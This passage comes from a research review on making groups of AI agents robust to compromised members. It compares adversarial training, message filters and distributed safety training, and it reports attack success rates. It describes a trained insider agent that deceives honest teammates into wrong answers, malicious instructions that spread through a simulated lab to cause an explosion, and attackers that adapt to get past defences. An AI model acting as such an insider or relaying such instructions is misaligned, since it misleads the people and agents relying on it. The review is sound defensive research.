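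In 37 of the 42 tests with models of the same size, trained groups also had a lower attack success rate than groups with an extra agent that inspects every message, and one test was a tie. However, the inspector was sometimes much better at preventing contagion. In the chain of 3-billion-parameter agents with one altered role description, contagion was 2.2% with an inspector and 35.6% with training.

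Choosing a safer model can protect a group of agents better than either defence. In complete graphs, attack success never exceeded 1.1% and contagion never exceeded 2.4% in an undefended group of GPT-4o-mini agents.

The learning attackers' contribution is also doubtful. Pan and colleagues trained another set of defenders against a fixed collection of attack prompts. Compared with this, training against learning attackers lowered attack success by 12% in the test with altered role descriptions but made only a marginal difference in the other two. In those two tests, most of the benefit apparently came from training on attacks of any kind.

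In all these tests, the attacker tried to make the group produce harmful text. An agent can often recognise a harmful request even when it can't tell whether a teammate's mathematics is correct. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well agents resist false arguments on ordinary questions.

### Preference training on attacked debates

Ju and colleagues trained agents directly to resist false arguments. In their debates, three honest agents and one insider discuss a difficult multiple-choice question for three rounds, and then the honest agents submit their final answers. The honest agents run Qwen3.5-9B. The insider is a smaller model that has learned to persuade them, and on each question it argues for a wrong option chosen at random in advance.

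The trained insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. An untrained copy of the same model, given the same instructions and wrong options, cut it only to 61.0%, and the strongest persuader from earlier work cut it to 42.8%. Experiments in which the attacker only follows a prompt, including most of those described so far, may therefore greatly understate the damage an insider can do.

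The honest agents sometimes gave up answers that they could easily have checked. One question asked for the sum of the numbers 1 to 4 in Python. An honest agent answered 10, then switched to 12 after reading the insider's claim that this was the sum.

The format probably contributed to such mistakes. Each reply had to be one to three sentences of argument followed by an option letter, which left little room for reasoning. Agents that reason at length before replying might do better.

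One of the three honest agents was also instructed to be extremely suggestible, which helped the insider. That can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because even if the suggestible agent had been wrong every time, the other two would have been right, on average, no more than 38% of the time.

#### Position and group size

Ju and colleagues also tested an insider trying to prevent agreement in a game where agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 20. The insider's success depended heavily on its position in the network. With five honest agents in a complete graph, it reduced the rate of agreement within 20 rounds from 38.4% to 17.7%. At the centre of a star, where all messages passed through it, it reduced the rate from 24.1% to 1.8%.

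At the tip of a star network, it did no harm, and agreement rose from 80.4% to 88.1%. The agent at the centre of that star was instructed to be stubborn, and because it kept its number, the others could converge on it. Stubbornness does no harm in this game because any shared number counts as success. In a debate with a right answer, a stubborn agent at the centre could keep the whole group on a wrong one.

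The insider still reduced agreement when there were more honest agents or more rounds. After 50 rounds in a complete graph, it had reduced agreement from 64.4% to 35.0% among four honest agents, and from 55.4% to 38.4% among eight. The larger group lost less, but still failed to agree in most games. This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to testing whether a larger group only delays the damage, although it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

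#### Filters compared with training

Back in the debate, Ju and colleagues compared three of the filters from the section on tolerance with adversarial training. The figures are the honest agents' final accuracy:

| Defence | No attack | With the trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT (ignores less confident agents) | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC (ignores a reply rated below the agent's own) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
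| W-MSR (ignores the dissenting answer with least support) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

W-MSR normally removes extreme numbers, so Ju and colleagues adapted it to drop the least popular dissenting answer. It probably did best of the three filters because the insider usually starts out alone. Once the insider has persuaded one honest agent, its answer may no longer be the least popular, and the filter can start discarding honest replies. The filter would also discard an expert's answer if no other agent agreed with it.

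The filters did no better in the number game. Agreement under attack was 14.0% with no defence, 23.3% with W-MSR, and just under 14% with each of the other two filters. SAC also cut agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% when no agent attacked. Ju and colleagues tested adversarial training only in the debate.

#### Consistent and swayed replies

To create the training data, Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the honest agents and saved what each honest agent had read before each of its replies. They had the honest agents' model write several new replies to each saved discussion. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched what the same agent had answered in the same round of a debate without the insider, and "swayed" otherwise. They then paired consistent replies with swayed replies to the same discussion, which produced 6,296 pairs, and used about 90% of the pairs for training.

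The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. It adjusts the model to lower the average of

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the consistent reply and y⁻ is the swayed one. π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives reply y after reading the discussion, and π₀(y) is the probability the original model gave it. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the weight given to changes from the original model.

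Before training, the two models are identical, so the expression equals 0.69. If the consistent reply becomes ten times as likely and the swayed one a tenth as likely, it falls to 0.49. Both replies come from the model itself, so the training makes one of the model's existing behaviors more frequent.

The trained agents scored 68.8% against the insider, nearly as high as untrained agents scored with no attacker. They also scored 68.1% against the strongest earlier persuader, up from 42.8% before training, even though they had not trained against it.

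#### Discernment or stubbornness

A reply labelled "consistent" can be wrong. Even without an attacker, the honest agents are wrong about 30% of the time, and the training then rewards them for keeping the wrong answer. If an agent under attack switches from its usual wrong answer to the right one, its reply is labelled "swayed", and the training pushes it back toward the wrong answer.

The labels can also reward an agent for changing its mind. If an honest teammate persuades the agent in the debate without the insider, the consistent reply includes that change. The goal of the training is for each agent to answer as it would have without the insider, which is sensible when the insider always lies.

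But in the training debates, the insider always lies and always argues for a wrong option. An agent could learn to spot bad reasoning, or it could learn to distrust anyone who dissents alone or writes in the insider's style. Any of these habits would help it do well in the test under attack, but only spotting bad reasoning would also let it learn from a lone expert.

Accuracy without an attack rose by 2.4 points, which is some evidence that the training did not make the agents harmfully stubborn. The gain may mean that the trained agents also resist each other's honest mistakes. However, the teammates are copies of the same model, so each has little information that the others lack, and this test would hardly show the harm from stubbornness. In Nilayam and colleagues' debates, Llama agents gained from an honest newcomer built on a different model, and stubborn agents would lose most of that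 gain. A better test would put the trained agents in a group with an honest teammate that can answer questions they can't.

Stengel-Eskin proposes Persuasion-Balanced Training, which teaches a model to accept helpful persuasion and resist harmful persuasion. The method uses branching dialogues between models to create examples of both, then applies preference training. Dialogues between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were enough to train a model with 70 billion. The resulting models resisted misinformation better and had the best overall results on data that mixed helpful and harmful persuasion.

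Models given Persuasion-Balanced Training were also better teammates in debates on trivia and common-sense questions. Before this training, when a strong model debated a weak one, whether the pair performed like the strong model or the weak one depended on which answered first. The agents hardened against the insider still need a similar test. Conversely, Ju and colleagues did not try Persuasion-Balanced Training as a defence against their insider.

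The figure of 68.8% also comes from tests against an insider that had learned only to persuade undefended agents. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents on attacks by an earlier version of this insider and tested them against the final version, but they did not retrain the insider against any of the defences. A retrained insider might find arguments that still work on the hardened agents, much as Xue and colleagues' retrained attacker got past their message filter.

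### Safety training for the whole group

A group can be less safe than its members, even when none of them is compromised. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of four agents built from Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary safety training. In a chain, a solver answers the question, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector fixes them and a decider gives the final answer. In a hierarchy, three analysts work separately and a synthesiser combines their results.

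To simulate a compromised agent, Chen and colleagues replaced one member with an unaligned copy, a version of the same model with most of its tendency to refuse removed. The table shows attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, before any further training:

| System | HarmBench | StrongReject | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench (toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned model | 17.0% | 59.1% | 44.0% | 21.4% |
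| Chain, all aligned | 17.6% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 24.2% |
| Hierarchy, all aligned | 19.5% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 27.2% |
| Chain, unaligned solver | 42.8% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 43.0% |
| Hierarchy, unaligned synthesiser | 52.8% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 63.5% |

The size of the effect in fully aligned groups depends on how each benchmark defines success. On HarmBench, success means that the final answer is harmful, while on the other three it means that the system complied instead of refusing. On StrongReject and JailbreakBench, the aligned groups complied far more often than the single model. On the 159 HarmBench requests, the chain gave only one more harmful answer than the single model, and the hierarchy gave four more. The groups apparently became much less likely to refuse, but often produced nothing that the HarmBench judge classified as harmful.

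Chen and colleagues conclude that designers have to train the system as a whole, because each agent's output affects what the next one does. But the wording of the roles may explain part of the effect. The solver is told to solve the question completely and commit to a specific answer, and the verifier is told that its only job is to find errors, so neither has much room to refuse. Giving a single model the solver's instructions would show how much of the increase comes from the wording rather than the interaction.

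#### One unaligned member

The unaligned copy is a mild form of compromise. It follows its role, doesn't try to mislead anyone, and differs from its teammates only in being much less likely to refuse. Its effect still depended heavily on its position. In the chain, an unaligned solver raised the HarmBench rate from 17.6% to 42.8%, while an unaligned agent in any later position left it at 20.8% or lower. In the hierarchy, an unaligned synthesiser raised the rate to 52.8%, while an unaligned analyst raised it to at most 27.0%.

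An attacker would prefer the last position in the hierarchy, as the simple model of a chain in an earlier section suggested, but not in this chain. One possible reason is that the solver has to write the answer, while the later agents mostly check or pass on what they receive, so an unaligned decider can do little harm if it receives a harmless draft.

Chen and colleagues tested chains of two to seven agents with an unaligned solver and found that longer chains gave no protection. The largest increase, from 17.0% to 49.1%, came in the longest chain. Chains don't take a majority vote, so added honest agents don't outvote the solver.

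#### Training without a central trainer

Chen and colleagues trained the group of agents on 380 harmful requests and 300 ordinary exam questions. Without the ordinary questions, the agents would have learned to refuse everything. The researchers ran the group eight times on each prompt and used DPO to train each agent to favour its messages from good runs over those from bad ones. On a harmful request, a run counted as good only if it ended in a safe answer and the agent's own message was harmless.

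One program could do all of this centrally, but the agents may belong to organisations that don't want to share their data. Chen and colleagues therefore give each agent its own copy of a small set of trainable weights and repeat three steps:

1. Each agent trains its copy on its own messages, with a penalty for moving far from a reference point.
2. The agents average their copies, after adding each agent's running correction.
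3. Each agent adds the gap between its copy and the average to its running correction. Its next reference point is the average minus that correction.

For example, one weight might be 3 in an agent's copy while the average is 2 and the agent's correction so far is 0. The correction then becomes 1, so the agent's next reference point is 2 − 1 = 1. If the agent's copy keeps deviating from the average in the same direction, the correction grows and pulls it back more strongly, until the copies agree. This procedure is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard optimisation method.

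Both the averaging and the correction proved necessary. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates for groups with one unaligned member:

| Training | Chain | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 52.8% |
| Each agent separately | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| Averaging without the correction | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| Averaging with the correction | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| One central trainer | 25.8% | 25.2% |

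Training the agents separately achieved almost nothing in the chain, which supports training the group together. However, the improvement may not carry over to other group sizes. In a chain of three with an unaligned solver, the untrained rate was 40.3%. The distributed method lowered it by only 3.1 points, and central training lowered it by 5.0.

The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues trained the unaligned agent along with the others. Some, perhaps most, of the improvement may come from restoring that agent's tendency to refuse rather than from its teammates learning to withstand it. The method is still useful to an operator who suspects that one agent has lost its safety training but doesn't know which, since it trains them all. It doesn't defend against an attacker who still controls the agent and can reject the update. An experimenter would have to leave the unaligned agent untrained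 to find out what its teammates had learned.

The distributed version combines the agents' copies by plain averaging, so a compromised agent could also shift every other agent's weights by reporting false ones. Because weights are numbers, the trimming rules described earlier could in principle protect this step. But honest copies also differ from one another because each agent trains for a different role, so trimming would discard some of what they had learned.

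## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training, and it can leave agents less useful to one another. The operator needs the extra compute only during training, but any loss of usefulness affects every later task, including the many in which no agent is compromised.

### Where the compute goes

In each round of adversarial training, designers have to produce attacks, run the whole system under them, and use the results to update the defenders. They have to repeat this as the attacker changes.

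In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) attack an agent by altering its observations in several steps. At each step, they calculate which small alteration would change the agent's behaviour most, then make it. This takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to find the gradient, the direction of steepest change. An ordinary training update also takes one pass in each direction, so an update preceded by k attack steps needs roughly k + 1 times as much computation, or six times as much when k is 5.

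The multiplier applies only to the network updates. If simulating the team takes 80% of ordinary training time and updating the network takes 20%, five attack steps make the updates take six times as long, but total training time only doubles (0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 2).

A learned attacker requires a second training run, because it has its own policy to update and needs many practice runs before its attacks do much harm. The Bayesian method described earlier updates the attacker five or ten times for each update of the defenders. Keeping old attackers adds more computation, because ten attackers and ten message filters make 100 pairings to test.

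For groups of language models, running the system probably takes the most compute. Four agents debating for three rounds produce twelve replies, and a model has to generate each one word by word.

### Counting the scenarios

In a team of ten, there are 10 ways to compromise one agent and 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to compromise two, so there are 55 ways to compromise one or two. If any number of agents may be compromised, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, excluding the one in which no agent is compromised.

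With four types of attack, the 55 scenarios become 220 if both agents in a compromised pair use the same type, or 10 × 4 + 45 × 4 × 4 = 760 if they can use different types.

If ten robots have the same abilities and similar surroundings, it hardly matters which of them an attacker controls, so the 55 scenarios reduce to about two. This simplification rarely works for groups of language models, because their members have different roles, tools and positions in the topology.

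Most designers therefore train on a random sample of scenarios. A thousand runs drawn at random from 1,023 equally likely scenarios take far less computation than training thoroughly on all of them, but each scenario has a 38% chance of never appearing. Even 100,000 runs average only about 98 per scenario, which may be too few for a learned attacker to become dangerous.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that when existing methods spread training over many scenarios, the simulated attackers stay weak, and so do the defenders that practise against them. In its experiments, teams trained by earlier methods coped with the disturbances they had trained on but did badly against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

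Sampling also can't cover attacks the designer left off the list. For example, a team that samples only single-agent attacks will never train against the coordinated Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues.

### One training run in detail

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, both starting from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The defender is a single agent with tools, so training a group would cost more. The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies, and can hide an instruction or a false claim in any of these.

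The attacker writes five tasks from each starting scenario, and the defender attempts each one eight times. A larger model judges every attempt. The defender earns 1 point for staying safe and 1 for completing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

One scenario therefore takes 40 attempts. If the published batch size of 64 refers to scenarios, the 120 training steps require about 307,000 attempts, each with its own verdict. A team of four agents, each doing as much work as this one, would need about 1.2 million agent runs. Before this training, Wang and colleagues also trained the attacker on about 20,000 example tasks, half of which another model had rewritten as attacks.

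They used four graphics processors (GPUs) for each of the two models but report neither GPU hours nor elapsed time, so readers can't work out how much compute the training used. The main text of *Evo-MARL*, which does train a group of language models, gives no GPU count, training time or number of runs.

In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker and defender learn from the same attempts, so training the attacker requires extra updates but no extra runs. The added compute seems worthwhile. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases, the attack success rate against the original model was 49.1%. Training against a fixed attacker, which kept writing new tasks but never improved, lowered the rate to 31.0%, and training against a learning attacker lowered it to 22.9%.

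Wang and colleagues lowered the rate further, to 17.8%, by giving more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores varied most. The defender learns by comparing its eight attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if all eight get the same score. Rewarding the attacker only for low defender scores gives it no incentive to avoid such tasks. The weights ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and were applied to both models' updates.

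After training, the final attacker still succeeded against the final defender in 49.8% of cases, down from 92.6% against the original model. The attacker also became better at attacking models it had never trained against, with its success rate rising from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5. Anyone who trains a strong attacker has to keep it from people who would misuse it, so Wang and colleagues withheld the process that generated their attack data.

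### How robustness grows with compute

The best measurements of the effect of extra compute come from single models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly studied models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker adds a short string to the text to make the model choose the wrong class. In each round of training, the researchers attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

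On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but more compute in total, because each round used more. Adversarial training took little compute compared with the models' original training. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

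Attackers can respond to adversarial training by using more compute. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker had to double its compute only when the defender quadrupled its own, the defender would need 100 times as much training compute to make attacks require ten times as much.

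The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters and fairly simple tasks. Increasing size alone didn't reliably make models more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs, found the same in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

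Neither study tested groups of agents. The same amount of adversarial training probably protects a group less than it protects a single agent, because training has to cover every position an attacker might hold and the attacker needs only one that works.

### Cheaper substitutes

#### Penalising dependence on teammates

A designer can try to make agents robust without simulating any attacker. The mutual-information paper does this with a method called MIR3, which trains the team on its ordinary task but replaces the reward r with

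r − λ I(h; a)

Here h is the agents' history of observations and actions, a is what they do next, I(h; a) is the mutual information between the two, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is much larger for a robot that copies its teammate's every turn than for one that mostly follows a reliable route. A compromised teammate can mislead the others only through what they observe, so agents that depend less on their history are harder to mislead.

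The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the total of this adjusted reward is a lower bound on a score that combines performance with and without an attack. The bound covers every possible set of compromised agents, so the designer doesn't have to list the sets. In six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 withstood a trained attacker better than four other methods. It also earned 14.29% more reward than the best alternative on ten small physical robots that had to gather in one place.

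The paper also compares training times, in seconds per epoch on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. MADDPG and QMIX are standard training methods without any defence, and each of the other methods builds on one of them.

| Method | StarCraft, with MADDPG | StarCraft, with QMIX | Ten robots gathering, with MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
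| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

MIR3 added 3% to 17% to the training time per epoch. The other four methods, which all calculate attacks, added 42% to 71% in StarCraft, with four soldiers, but made each epoch 2.6 to 4.6 times as long with the ten robots, so the gap may grow with the size of the team. The StarCraft differences are uncertain because the margins of error on the MADDPG times are about as large as the gaps between methods. These figures also don't account for how many epochs each method needs.

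MIR3 is less demanding to train, but it has drawbacks. When λ exceeded 0.0005, the agents stopped using their history, and performance collapsed both with and without an attack. A designer therefore still needs some simulated attacks to choose λ. The penalty also discourages agents from using evidence about which teammate is compromised, whereas the Bayesian method trains them to use it. The paper concedes that training against explicit attackers may work better when a team faces only one or very few threats.

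#### Penalising sudden changes in behaviour

ERNIE, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, penalises an agent whose behaviour changes a lot when its observation changes a little. The penalty is

max over δ of D(π(o + δ), π(o))

where δ is a change to the observation o, no larger than a set size, and D measures how far apart the two resulting behaviours are. Finding the worst δ takes the gradient steps described above, so ERNIE still pays for producing attacks, but it saves the cost of training an attacker.

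A second version deals with compromised teammates. It looks for the changes to a few agents' actions that would most alter the team's estimate of its future reward, then penalises that difference. Checking every combination would take a lot of computation. With ten agents and nine possible actions each, there are 45 × 8 × 8 = 2,880 ways to change two agents' actions at once. Bukharin and colleagues instead change one agent at a time, choosing the most harmful change each time, which takes at most about 180 checks. In their experiments, changing a single agent's action was enough.

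Both versions assume that similar situations require similar behaviour. That is often true of steering, but a traffic light turning from amber to red is a small change that should completely alter a car's behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments aren't always smooth.

They also found that the training could be unstable, because a small change in the attack could cause a large change in the policy. Their remedy lets the policy anticipate how the attack will respond to each update, but it requires two more backward passes. Larger networks held up better than small ones as conditions moved further from those in training, so robustness may also require a larger network.

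There is little evidence that adversarial training protects against compromised agents. Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on four traffic-light controllers, changing a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. ERNIE kept a higher reward than the alternatives, but an agent that misbehaves at most 5% of the time is a much weaker threat than one an attacker controls throughout.

#### Evolved attacks and simulated teammates

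*Evo-MARL* avoids a second training run by evolving a pool of attack prompts. Recombining prompts takes almost no compute, but the program still has to run the whole group of agents to find out which prompts work. This method may also miss attacks that random changes to existing prompts are unlikely to produce. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) says that research on evolved attacks has barely explored interaction between agents.

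*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes work that trains a defender against a varied population of attacking models, so that it doesn't adapt to just one. Each attacker needs its own training, so the added variety takes more compute.

Designers can also avoid running the whole group by training an agent on saved messages from its teammates, as Ju and colleagues did in their preference training. A new reply to a saved discussion takes one model call instead of a dozen or more. Alternatively, one model could play all the teammates, much as AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the tools' replies. Saved messages don't change in response to what the agent says, so training on them can't show whether its reply would have stopped a false claim from spreading. Simulated teammates can respond, but perhaps not as the real ones would.

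### Lost usefulness

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how much cooperation a group of agents loses when it is made more secure. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents, including a manager and an engineer who controls the laboratory robot. Once the agents had started work, the experimenters sent one of the other five a malicious instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. The agents usually passed it on in their own words.

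The study compared two kinds of defence, neither of which involves training. One adds a general safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other, which Peigné and colleagues call a vaccine, gives every agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each has a passive version, in which the agent is wary of suspicious requests or refuses them, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading.

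Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence. In a separate test, they took 30 agents from ordinary simulations and gave each one six harmless but unusual instructions. The averages for five OpenAI models were as follows:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 53.5% |
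| Active instruction | 87.8% | 59.9% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.7% |

(The last column averages the five models that the paper lists. The averages printed in the paper differ by up to about a point, perhaps because they include a sixth model. Peigné and colleagues report 5,400 trials, which fits six models, and the two versions of the paper disagree about the number.)

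Safety instructions made the agents much less cooperative. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion with either instruction, up from 80.6% without a defence. However, it followed only 26.1% of the harmless requests with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one, down from 91.7% without a defence. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions reduced cooperation and led to more explosions.

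The vaccines barely reduced agents' cooperation with harmless requests. With the passive vaccine, the same version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion and still followed 91.7% of these requests. Peigné and colleagues write that their defences tend to reduce collaboration, but in their results this is true only of the instructions. The passive vaccine wasn't reliable, though, since GPT-4o mini agents caused an explosion in half the simulations with or without it.

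Following odd requests is also a rough measure of usefulness, because a sensible agent might question a strange instruction. Peigné and colleagues note that compliance may not track how well a group works together. They tested one laboratory, one malicious goal and fairly simple attacks. Their results show how much usefulness adversarial training can remove, but designers can't use them to predict the loss in their own systems.

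Studies of trained agents have mostly found no loss on ordinary tasks. Accuracy rose slightly in *Evo-MARL* and in Ju and colleagues' debates. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. MIR3 did not harm cooperation when λ was small enough. With AgentSafeEvo, accuracy barely changed on calling software functions (from 66.1% to 66.0%), but rose from 30.3% to 43.7% on household planning tasks and from 21.8% to 48.0% on questions that require several tools in sequence.

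These gains don't show that robustness comes without trade-offs. Half of AgentSafeEvo's starting scenarios were harmless, so the defender also got a great deal of practice at ordinary tool use. Comparing it with the original model measures the combined effect of that practice and the safety training. A fairer comparison would be with another copy of the model that got the same amount of practice without any attacks.

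AgentSafeEvo shows a similar trade-off between safety and planning. When Wang and colleagues applied the task weights only to the attacker, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench was 14.1%, compared with 17.8% for the full method. But accuracy on the household planning tasks was also lower, at 29.1% instead of 43.7%.

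## Why robustness may fail to carry over to new attacks

A team that withstands the attacks it trained on may still fail against one that nobody thought to include. "New" can mean several things here:

- Fresh examples of a known attack: the same insider argues for wrong answers to questions the team hasn't seen.
- An unseen type of attack: a team that practised against false messages meets a robot that blocks an aisle.
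- An adaptive attacker: someone studies the finished defence and searches for whatever still gets past it.
- A changed setting: the attack is familiar, but the team has a different task, size or topology.

A team that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand another. In StarCraft, for example, teams trained with ROMANCE did much worse against Wolfpack, which was new to them, than against the kind of attack they had trained against. Neither result predicts how they would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

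### The argument for relying on adversarial training

Researchers seldom spell out why adversarial training should protect a team after deployment. The reasoning seems to be:

1. Training finds the strongest attacks in its threat set.
2. The agents learn to withstand those attacks.
3. Real attacks will resemble the ones in the threat set.
4. The team will work in conditions that resemble its training.

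The conclusion that the team will withstand real attacks depends on all four premises. A designer who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that they all hold.

### Go programs and newly trained opponents

The clearest test of this reasoning comes from Go, a two-player board game. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained only to beat KataGo and won 97% of their games, even though it loses to human amateurs. The opponent exploited KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a closed loop. One of the paper's authors learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

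Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small fraction of the program's training games from positions with such loops. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the opponent. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. They froze each defended program and trained new opponents against it:

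| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on looped positions | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on looped positions | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | under 5% |
| Different kind of network | 78% | – |

The opponent in the first row was the original one with some extra training. Before that training, it had lost every game against the defended program.

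The opponent that won 91% of its games used an unrelated trick, but all the others found another version of the loop. People find these versions about equally easy to counter, but the programs failed to apply what they had learned from one version to the next. KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Loops have an enormous number of variants, which differ in size, in the stones they enclose and in the fighting around them. They rarely occur when the program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. Each attacker uses only one or two variants because those are enough to win, so training against that attacker leaves the other variants uncovered.

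The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and Tseng and colleagues measure how far in "visits". At 64 visits per move, its play is already superhuman. The opponent that won 81% of its games was playing against a program using 512 visits, and it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. It also needed about 500 days of computing on one data-centre GPU to win 60% of games at 256 visits. But the final opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

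In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, again at 65,536 visits. Nobody appears to have published a test of later networks.

These experiments concern opponents, not teammates, and defending against a compromised teammate is harder in some ways and easier in others. KataGo can treat every opponent as hostile, while an honest agent has to keep cooperating with teammates that are probably honest too. A language-model agent can also write anything, whereas an attacker in Go is limited to legal moves. But the other honest members of a team can make up for one agent's mistake, and an attacker may not get thousands of practice runs against a frozen copy of the team.

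Teammates can expose weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes a cooking-game agent that earned 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses, even though the training method prevents the partner from simply sabotaging the task. The agent had received no adversarial training, so the result shows how brittle a cooperative policy can be but does not show how a defence fails.

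### Attacks that training finds and misses

Training often misses strong attacks. In three of the nine Go rounds, the new opponent did poorly against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat. The opponent from the ninth round beat all three of those versions, so the earlier opponents' failures did not mean that the versions were robust. Tseng and colleagues think that the weaker opponents had got stuck on poor strategies. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

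Attackers built from language models can also settle on a narrow class of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, reports that this often happened under one training set-up. More varied attackers find more successful attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on single agents, used three attacking models. The best of them found 15, 16 and 24 distinct successful inputs against the three defending models, while all three together found 25, 30 and 53. Some of that gain must come from having three times as many attempts.

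The premise that agents learn to withstand the attacks they practise against has much better support. In Go, each new version of the program soon won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had just trained on. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding the attack. The program still rarely won every game, although its opponents were weak players.

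### Attacks of another kind

A real attacker may act differently from the simulated ones. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on simulated teams that control robot hands, drones, traffic and the voltage of a power grid. They disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. For observations and actions, they disturbed either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly. A team that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent had noisy observations.

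These experiments show that robustness to one disturbance doesn't predict robustness to another. But most of the teams had trained without any disturbance, so it remains unclear how well adversarial training would have transferred. The disturbances were also mild compared with a full compromise. When the researchers interfered with one agent's actions, the attacker's policy had a weight of only 20% in that agent's behaviour.

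Some defences for single models have also failed against new attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, recounts that adversarial training countered one-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step attacks. Another defence countered those, and further attacks beat that defence. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites similar results for reinforcement-learning agents, some of which failed under new kinds of disturbance despite being trained for robustness.

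### Attackers that respond to the defence

*Adaptive Adversaries* measures how much an attacker gains by watching the defender. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. In each contest, the attacker had up to fifteen rounds and saw how the defender had answered its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh every time. The table shows the share of contests in which an attack succeeded:

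| Defender | In the first round | Within fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

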